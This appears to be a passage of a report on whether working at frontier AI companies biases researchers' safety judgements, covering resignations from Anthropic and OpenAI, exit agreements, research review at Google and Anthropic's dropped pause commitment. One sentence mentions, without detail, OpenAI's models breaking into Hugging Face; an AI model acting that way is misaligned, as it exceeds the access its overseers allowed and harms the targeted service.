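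Safety researchers are also paid well enough to save, which should make it easier to resign. But savings don't solve the problem of a work visa, and the threat about the aid sector would be credible in AI safety too, because only a few companies have the most advanced models.

Researchers at a company that says its purpose is to make AI safe should have less need to disguise a warning as advice about product quality. But leogao reported that alignment work at OpenAI got more support when somebody could argue that it would make models more capable. A shared goal could also make bias harder to notice. Kate knew that she and the product team wanted different things, and she chose her words accordingly. A safety researcher who believes in her company's mission has no such reminder that its interests might differ from her own. The interviews and surveys don't test this, because most of the ethics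 staff never shared their employer's main goal.

The contrast between the crane simulator and the payday lender probably applies best to safety researchers at AI companies. A researcher who finds a broken safeguard is like the engineer who worked on the crane simulator, because the company wants the safeguard to work. A researcher who concludes that nobody should build the next model is closer to the engineer at the lender. Some objections larger than a broken safeguard can succeed, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted costly delays in 2026, but neither company gave up building more powerful models.

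## Accounts by researchers who joined, stayed or left

A few people from frontier AI companies have described their workplaces under their own names. Readers can therefore consider what each person did, how long they stayed and what they gave up by leaving, which they can't do with an anonymous survey. Four of the fullest accounts come from people who left Anthropic, but only one of them, Mrinank Sharma, was clearly a safety researcher.

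### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. He first researched how to train models to operate a computer and rose to lead a team responsible for research infrastructure, so it was not his job to judge how dangerous the models were. He left around the end of August 2026. By his own account, he then had hundreds of conversations with journalists, staff at other AI companies and people working on AI safety before publishing a letter to his former colleagues on 26 November. He updated the letter on 1 December.

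Zarkesh joined Anthropic because he believed that AI would go better if the people building it understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He still thinks the founders were sincere, that the company selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But if Anthropic was the more careful company, keeping it ahead looked altruistic, and compromises on safety became easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by how strong a case anyone seemed to need for a decision that might make the company fall behind.

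He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first, Anthropic wasn't sure it should do research on making models more capable. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to favour progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems. He also says competition weakened the company's safety policies. His examples are that it removed its commitment to pause and retreated from a plan to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store business customers' data.

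Each of these changes could also have been a reasonable response to rivals who were going ahead anyway. Zarkesh himself gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recent decisions in the opposite direction: letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next big training run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier of AI largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. In the letter, Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic's staff a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, because a kinder view of them would make Anthropic's own speed harder to defend.

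Whether an employee thinks Anthropic's strategy reduces risk can depend on how careful she believes its rivals are. She might, for example, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if Anthropic leads and 20% if a rival does. If Anthropic holds back, it has a 30% chance of leading, which makes the overall risk 17%. If it pushes hard, its chance of leading rises to 60% and the risk falls to 14%, but the faster race adds two percentage points, for a total of 16%. Pushing hard is slightly safer. She might then meet some of the rival's staff, decide that they are more careful than she thought, and lower her figure for them from 20% to 14%. The overall risk is now 12.8% if Anthropic holds back and 13.6% if it pushes hard. Her opinion of Anthropic hasn't changed, but by her own figures its strategy of pushing hard now makes catastrophe more likely.

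Few employees have worked at the rival, so most have only weak evidence for the belief that the whole calculation depends on. They also have a personal reason not to revise it. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. That possibility became harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns. He describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

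He questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but says he didn't fully appreciate how motivated his reasoning was until he left. He thinks biases are particularly hard to recognise when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share them.

Zarkesh applies this to a current dispute over how companies could slow down together. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how poorly a model predicts text and which companies normally guard closely. He calls this an olive branch, but concedes that OpenAI may expect to benefit commercially from a scheme based on this measure, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Any other scheme would have flaws too, so Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable objection. He doubts that even Anthropic could tell whether the flaws or its competitive position had led it to object.

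At the end of the letter, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying a *Business Insider* report, Zarkesh complained that Amodei had given OpenAI's disclosure a single dismissive sentence in an essay. He recalled that while at Anthropic he had described its culture as a "hive mind", without realising that its distrust might be turning its most important potential partners into enemies. He had been afraid of OpenAI, which seemed to him rash and too relaxed about some risks, and he now thought he had also been too prejudiced against Altman. He urged his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, as he had.

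People are usually more credible when they admit a bias of their own than when they accuse others of one. But Zarkesh's new view makes his resignation look right, and some of the people who improved his opinion of Anthropic's competitors worked for those competitors. His change of view may therefore be a correction or a new bias. Some of his doubts were his reasons for leaving, so his conversations can't have created all of them.

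### Three other departures from Anthropic

Ivan Vendrov worked in a junior role at Anthropic from October 2022 until he resigned in April 2023. He had previously spent more than five years as a software engineer at Google, and is now a researcher at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. NDTV summarises his essay, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*.

Within weeks of joining, Vendrov began to wonder whether the work matched the mission. It seemed to him that the company was prioritising products such as automated customer support to pay for bigger models and more research. He also doubted that its approach to alignment would keep working as models grew. He had a gut feeling that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he found his colleagues' arguments very persuasive. "I can't win any of the arguments", he recalls thinking, and he decided he needed to work harder and find stronger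 evidence.

Losing an argument is weaker evidence of being wrong when the winners have spent months refining their case and the loser is a new employee with a hunch. Vendrov responded by taking on the whole burden of proof, so nobody needed to tell him to be quiet. But the arguments don't seem to have changed his mind. He became unhappy and stressed, wrote in his journal that he didn't feel safe at Anthropic, and left. In the terms used for Ruth, the invented adviser, his departure was a selection effect rather than a distortion.

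He also describes brilliant colleagues and leaders who could be receptive to criticism. After someone surprised the staff with a sushi chef, a co-founder wrote on the company's Slack that he felt uncomfortable because they weren't there to get rich. He said he would have preferred rice and beans.

Vendrov left before his equity cliff, when an employee's first shares vest. He says he hadn't thought about equity once in about eight months, until a friend's surprise brought it up. That is easier to believe of early 2023, when Anthropic was worth a tiny fraction of what it is now. He reconstructed much of the essay from memory, gives only the gist of conversations, and warns readers not to generalise from his experience to the whole company. The journal entry is more reliable than the dialogue because he wrote it at the time.

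Mrinank Sharma had much more direct experience of safety work. According to Landymore in *Doom and Gloom*, he had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. He had studied why models flatter their users, built defences against the use of AI in bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. His last day was 9 February 2026.

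In his resignation letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. He saw this in himself, in society, and in the company, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't name a decision that had gone wrong or say who applied the pressure. In a footnote, he said he had written about the subject in two internal documents, one on strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented it.

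The one person in this group who clearly worked on safety could say little about how the pressure affected that work. His letter was only partly an alarm about AI, though many news reports treated it as one. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises. He also thanked his colleagues for their kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions, said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, and hoped to explore a poetry degree. The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure, but not that the pressure changed a safety finding.

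Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic understood it well, he said, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private.

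Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is consistent with his statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, if he was objecting to the race itself. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight, and that this worried him about the future. In four months at the company, he had time to learn what his colleagues feared but few chances to see how it handled a difficult release.

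He gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving when he did, but still has equity in OpenAI. A warning that slowed the whole industry could therefore cost him money. One that damaged only Anthropic might make him slightly richer, but he criticised both companies.

### Colleagues who agreed with Coxon and stayed

"It's what we've all been saying," an Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat after Coxon resigned, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public and that this was good. Working at Anthropic hadn't convinced these employees that AI was safe, and they had been discussing their fears with one another but not publicly.

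Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic then agreed with parts of Coxon's warning under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that Anthropic had mostly avoided such public rebukes until then.

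Both men said this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its safety researchers can evidently say some very unwelcome things. It is less clear that a junior employee could have done the same. Hubinger and Marks lead teams, and Coxon had spoken before them. In Asch's line-judging experiments, a single dissenter made it much easier for the next person to disagree.

Predicting a distant catastrophe is also different from objecting to a product. In a follow-up quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Hubinger said that he thought the risk from present models was low, as the company's latest risk report also concluded. He was worried about superintelligence emerging from recursive self-improvement. He may well be right on both points. But whether Anthropic can release its present models depends on the judgement about those models, and a researcher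 could be frank about superintelligence while being too easily reassured about an upcoming release. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of catastrophe for years, so an employee who does the same isn't contradicting him.

Marks also wrote that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. If working at an AI company steadily reduced people's fears, one would expect the longest-serving staff to be the calmest. However, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). They may have started out more worried than later recruits, and could have grown calmer since while remaining the most worried people at the company.

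Coxon and Marks also explain the companies' behaviour in similar ways. Marks attributed it to commercial incentives and the belief that other developers are less responsible. He wrote that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make an extinction-level outcome less likely. The person who left and the people who stayed largely agree about the danger, but differ on whether a worried researcher can do more good inside the company.

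Researchers may be more biased in judging whether their presence at an AI company helps than in judging the size of the risk. There is hardly any evidence on whether it helps, and each researcher's way of life depends on the answer. If Marks decided that his presence didn't help, he would lose his colleagues and his purpose at work. Someone who resigned and then decided that staying would have helped would have to admit to having thrown away that chance.

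Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, which meant many employees could sign without defying their own leaders. The letter shows how many were willing to ask for a slowdown across the industry, but it is weak evidence of how many would have asked their own company to slow down alone.

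Six people told The Irish Times that after Coxon resigned, some workers urged top executives to pause until proper safeguards existed. Two people who attended an OpenAI staff meeting that week said Altman told employees the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The executives were at least listening, though Altman's offer depended on what other companies did.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

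Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of them also cited personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. The "hive mind" Zarkesh described therefore reflected the founders' experience of working at OpenAI. Their judgement of the company passed to thousands of recruits, most of whom had no such experience to compare it with.

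Other people have left OpenAI over safety since then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes about how much to prioritise safety, six months after Altman was briefly removed as chief executive. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned in February 2026 with an essay in *The New York Times*. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. She objected to a source of revenue, rather like the engineer who objected to payday lending.

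Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has since co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe this and still think Anthropic is the most careful company, if they expect it to build the most powerful systems first.

Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not internalised the stakes. Coxon and leogao, who works there, disagree about whether to work at the company, but both describe a place where indifference was more common than suppressed fear.

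The Google DeepMind staff in these accounts are mostly unnamed. Some met employees of OpenAI and Anthropic after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and many of those present agreed that companies were building AI too quickly. Axios notes that researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety before Coxon, but after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

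### Weighing the testimony

People who leave quietly are missing from this evidence, as are contented staff who stay. Someone who leaves for a start-up or another job has little reason to publish a letter about the old employer's culture, and few contented staff describe their satisfaction publicly. VKTR reported that in the weeks around Sharma's resignation, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left Anthropic to "start something new", and Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety there, joined OpenAI. Scandinaro's move suggests that not everybody at Anthropic shared the distrust of OpenAI that Zarkesh describes.

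The accounts also differ in how much time the researchers had to revise them. Coxon posted his criticisms as he resigned, and Sharma wrote to his colleagues before he left. Zarkesh waited three months, during which his views changed considerably. If he had written down in August what he thought of Altman and of Anthropic's effect on the world, he could now show how much of the change came before he left and how much after.

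People who leave also join new groups with their own opinions. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. They would presumably have liked to hear that he had seen the company break its safety promises, but he had told Axios in September that he had not. That admission is more credible because it didn't help his cause. For the same reason, Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence deserves more weight than his statement that it is trying its best. Zarkesh's praise for the company is harder to judge. He now associates with its critics, but he was writing to former colleagues he wanted to persuade, so he may have praised it only out of tact.

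Nobody can tell from these accounts how common motivated reasoning is. If Zarkesh is right about himself, motivated reasoning affected at least one thoughtful employee who was already having doubts. But he could be wrong, because people who change their minds often come to think their old beliefs were less honest than they were.

### Anthropic's low turnover

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 employees. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. This reply doesn't address what the former employees said about growth. Anthropic had less freedom to reply in the weeks before the listing. In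 October it declined to answer a Los Angeles Times columnist's questions about its prospectus, citing rules on what companies may say before they sell shares.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its listing, on 26 October. According to the website Freedom Bunker (2026), the company's listing documents put "regrettable attrition" at 1% over the twelve months to September and credit its culture. Companies generally use that term for the loss of people they wanted to keep. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, so 1% would be around 50 such departures at most. Sharma, Zarkesh and Coxon all left during those twelve months.

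If the figure is right, such departures can't have changed the average opinion of the whole workforce much. If 30% of the 5,300 employees had serious doubts and all 53 who left were among them, the share of doubters would fall only to 29.3%. But in a team of 20 with five doubters, losing two of them would reduce the share from 25% to 17%. The figure may also leave out the departures that matter most here, since a manager who sees a persistent critic as a nuisance might not regret losing her.

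A contented workforce would have low turnover, but so would a workplace that wears down doubts, because an employee who has come to agree with her colleagues no longer has her doubts as a reason to leave. People can also stay without being contented or persuaded. Marks says that many staff desperately want to slow down, yet very few leave.

Some of them may be too new to have left. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates from Anthropic's age and growth that its median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Coxon told Axios that shares begin to vest after six months, so a recruit with growing doubts has a good reason to wait at least that long. If only a quarter of a company's staff had been there longer than a year, and 4% of that quarter but none of the newer staff left each year,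 the company would report attrition of 1%.

Hiring could also keep turnover low. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays reporting by Axios. Honest answers would help the company find people who care more about the mission than the money, and such people might stay because they believe in it. But candidates can guess which answer the interviewer wants. In an unverified account, one anonymous candidate admitted that they would not be happy with that outcome.

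The listing will test how much money matters in employees' decisions to stay. If unsold shares have been keeping unhappy employees at Anthropic, departures should rise in 2027 as the restrictions on selling end. A rise alone wouldn't prove that the shares had kept unhappy employees there, because contented people also stop working when they become rich. It would help to know whether the safety researchers who left had already been arguing for slower development, and whether those who stayed were still arguing for it.

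## Documented cases of companies shaping research or speech

Emails, contracts and policies can show what a company asked its researchers to write or sign, even when the people involved later disagree about the reasons. They preserve the original wording, whereas Ivan Vendrov had to reconstruct most of his conversations at Anthropic from memory. Such documents are central to four disputes, two at OpenAI and one each at Google and Anthropic.

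### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020 Google added a step to its checks on research papers. The usual review looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Under the new procedure, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on "sensitive topics", including face analysis, race, gender, China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services.

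Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which reprints a Reuters investigation, describes what happened to three papers, including one about the software that recommends videos on services such as YouTube. A senior Google manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they needn't hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that such software could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, the authors wrote instead that it could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google's products.

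Both versions could be true, since the same software might do either. But someone who read only the published paper wouldn't learn what had worried its authors.

In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the third paper, which showed that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google published that finding, but the researchers cut a passage on how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. A company lawyer might want that passage removed even if it was accurate, because someone suing Google could quote it in court.

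That December, Timnit Gebru, who led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google with Margaret Mitchell, left the company after a dispute over a paper she had co-written. The paper argued that AI that mimics language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish, while Google says it accepted her resignation and brought it forward. Jeff Dean, a senior vice-president, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. Reuters couldn't determine whether the paper had gone through the new sensitive-topics review, so the dispute may have been unrelated to it. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. Gebru's paper was published the following month.

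An independent reviewer could have made the same complaint as Dean. It matters more whether Google would also have sent back a paper that dwelled on the benefits of language models and ignored the harms. All the requests Reuters described would have made Google's technology look better, but Reuters was looking for such requests, and Google declined to comment. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so three examples don't show how often Google made such requests.

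The edits restricted what the researchers said, and the reported emails contain no sign that they had changed their minds. The departures of Gebru and Mitchell also changed who was on the ethics team. Beliefs could have shifted later, both among the researchers, because people tend to believe what they have argued, and among Google engineers who read the paper on recommendations, because they would have seen only the reassuring version.

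### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to her description, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign risked losing vested equity. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

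Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so even if they refused to sign the exit documents. He admitted that the documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it and should have. But Vox then reported, based on documents it had obtained, that Altman, the chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and the former head of personnel Diane Yoon had signed some of the provisions for taking equity back. One termination letter required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units.

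What the executives knew is still disputed. Any one of them could have signed without reading the clause, but it is harder to believe that none of them had read it.

After about a week of reporting and public anger, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released most former staff from the agreements they had signed. Few of them said so publicly at first, so some observers doubted that OpenAI had released many people, but Piper was confident that it had.

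The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never meant to carry it out. If a former employee had $1 million of vested equity and thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel it if she spoke, speaking would cost her an expected $100,000.

This is the clearest speech restriction of the four cases because the agreement limited what signers could say without changing what they believed. It could still have misled other people. Suppose 100 employees leave, 15 of them would normally publish serious criticisms, and the agreement silences 12 of those 15. An outsider then hears from three critics. She could allow for the others' silence if she knew about the agreement, but nobody who had signed it could tell her about it. Job candidates and remaining staff would hear from the same three critics.

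When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked on the superalignment team, he posted that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, according to The American Bazaar.

### OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economist who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED later reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI might harm the economy. The sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits*, a summary of the same article, reports that Cunningham complained of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting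 as the company's de facto advocacy arm.

OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Kwon had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. This is a reasonable request of a company that builds the technology, since it can act on harms as well as describe them. But the request could also give managers a reason to hold back a worrying result until they can announce a solution with it, which would delay results about the hardest problems the most.

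OpenAI has since published research on job losses, so it clearly hadn't banned the subject. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18% of US jobs were at relatively higher risk in the near term, and that employers were more likely to reorganise or expand those jobs than to cut them, according to Morningstar. That is nearly 30 million of the country's around 160 million jobs. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. It also describes the transition as something the company can shape as well as observe, which is close to Kwon's position.

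The estimate may well be right, but it doesn't resolve the complaint, which was about what the company was reluctant to publish. Suppose a team completes 20 sound studies, ten reassuring and ten worrying, and publishes nine of the reassuring ones and three of the worrying ones. Readers would see 12 studies, 75% of them reassuring, even though nobody had altered any data. To detect this selection, they would need a list of every project the team had started and the reason each unpublished one had stopped. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* explains how the team sets its priorities, beginning with its strong belief that AI is transformational, but that explanation doesn't show which finished studies went unpublished.

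If the four sources are right, OpenAI restricted what its economists could say, which changed who was on the team. That change could outlast the restrictions, because if the people keenest to publish bad news leave, the remaining team will publish less of it without any instruction. Cunningham now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, according to his staff page there, *Tom Cunningham*. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage also gave wanting more freedom to publish as a reason for leaving, though he still thought OpenAI was an exciting place for many kinds of work.

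### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind its models. Williams and Freund show that the policy's exception for less careful rivals grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. On 24 February 2026, the third version dropped the commitment to pause.

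Anthropic (2026) said it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and by the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. For instance, the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

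The company emphasised competition more when it spoke to reporters. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that a company statement cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, orders the reasons differently in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the change was mainly about correcting design flaws, and that he had known for some time that the prospects for regulation were poor. He considered the change urgent, partly because dropping the commitment at the last possible moment might have sent a much worse signal to other companies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. A critic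 could use the same facts to argue that the company dropped the promise when keeping it was about to become difficult.

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky thought such claims were probably partly true, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what, and he couldn't recall encountering such a promise himself. A third commenter was astonished that people could write so much about the decision without mentioning money, given that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, as did Karnofsky through his marriage.

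Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now think safety commitments from any AI company are worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to accept it because they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They valued the new risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, but pointed out that the company still largely assesses its own work.

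Karnofsky says he learned that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. But he also says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for such policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with this policy as his primary focus. The change in the company's position may therefore be partly a selection effect, because someone who had never favoured a unilateral pause took charge of the policy.

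### Telling learning from pressure

If Anthropic's leaders changed their minds because of evidence, they should be able to show what they learned and when. Dated drafts and internal messages would show whether their doubts about pausing began before or after a pause started to look expensive. It would help even more if they had written down in 2023 which findings would make them give up the commitment. The policy's exception for reckless rivals partly did this, but Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the exception.

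Anthropic now keeps a better record of its smaller promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The target date was January 2027. Anthropic expressed moderate confidence in meeting the goal and declared it complete in October. Readers can use the original wording to check whether the company made the goal easier before declaring success. If Anthropic weakened goals that cost it revenue more often than equally difficult goals that didn't, that would be evidence of pressure. However, the log doesn't record who argued for a change, and Anthropic decides when it has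 met a goal.

Karnofsky felt pressure under the old policy to find that models were below the thresholds, and Anthropic could test more directly whether such pressure biased its assessments. Now that crossing a threshold no longer requires a pause, reviewers could reassess test results from 2025 with the models' names removed. If the new assessments were more worrying than the originals, the old policy may have biased the originals. Reviewers in 2026 might also be more worried for other reasons, so the test should include models that were nowhere near a threshold, where the policy created no pressure. If concern rose only for the borderline models, it would be hard to explain except as an effect of the old policy.

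Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced its six-week training delay in November (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is much shorter than the pause of possibly several years that Karnofsky had feared, and the shares may have risen for other reasons, but the rise makes it harder to argue that investors will punish any delay.

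Amodei still describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This sounds much like the commitment the company removed nine months earlier, but it has no threshold that an outsider could check. He has also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. As in the February policy, the company recommends more for the whole industry than it will do alone.

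### Influence that leaves no documents

Google's review involved several departments and OpenAI's agreement needed a signature, so both produced documents that reporters could obtain. A manager can stop inviting a researcher to meetings without writing anything down. If a researcher avoids a subject because she expects trouble from reviewers, there is no draft to compare with the published paper. A gradual drift towards her colleagues' opinions produces no document either.

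The public record therefore overrepresents restricted speech relative to other kinds of influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's reviewers weaken ten papers in a year, while informal discouragement stops 40 researchers from starting a project. If one in five of the weakened papers becomes publicly known, but only one in a hundred of the abandoned projects, the public will learn of two papers and probably no projects. Someone who counted the known cases would conclude that formal review was the whole problem.

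Leaks can also make formal review look more one-sided than it is, because employees are more likely to leak an email telling researchers to strike a positive tone than one in which a manager tells them to keep a damning paragraph. A random sample of review correspondence would be much more informative, but only the company could provide it.

A fall in the number of documented cases also would not mean that companies were interfering less. Laws that protect staff who speak out may bring more documents to light, but managers know this and may put fewer requests in writing. After Reuters quoted the email about tone, a cautious manager at Google could have made the next such request by phone.

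## Comparisons of findings by employer, funder and prior view

Pressure may affect what researchers conclude even when no email or contract records it. If it does, researchers who work for a company or take its money should on average report different findings from those who don't. Medicine has much more data on this than AI, because researchers have published thousands of clinical trials and most reports name the funder.

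### Who paid for the trial

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers. Each paper compared studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or medical device with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

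Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, one would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to report the same. The reviewers rated the evidence for the 27% figure as moderate and for the 34% figure as low. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

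The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well researchers had randomised their patients, kept track of them or reported all their outcomes. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

A company can get a favourable answer from a well-run trial by choosing what to test. If it compares a high dose of its own drug with a low dose of a rival's, its drug will probably look better even if the company randomises the patients, blinds the doctors and reports every number honestly. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites a study which found that when trials used unequal doses, the drug under study usually had the higher one. A company may also pay for trials only of drugs it has good reason to think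 are better, in which case an unbiased researcher would get favourable results too.

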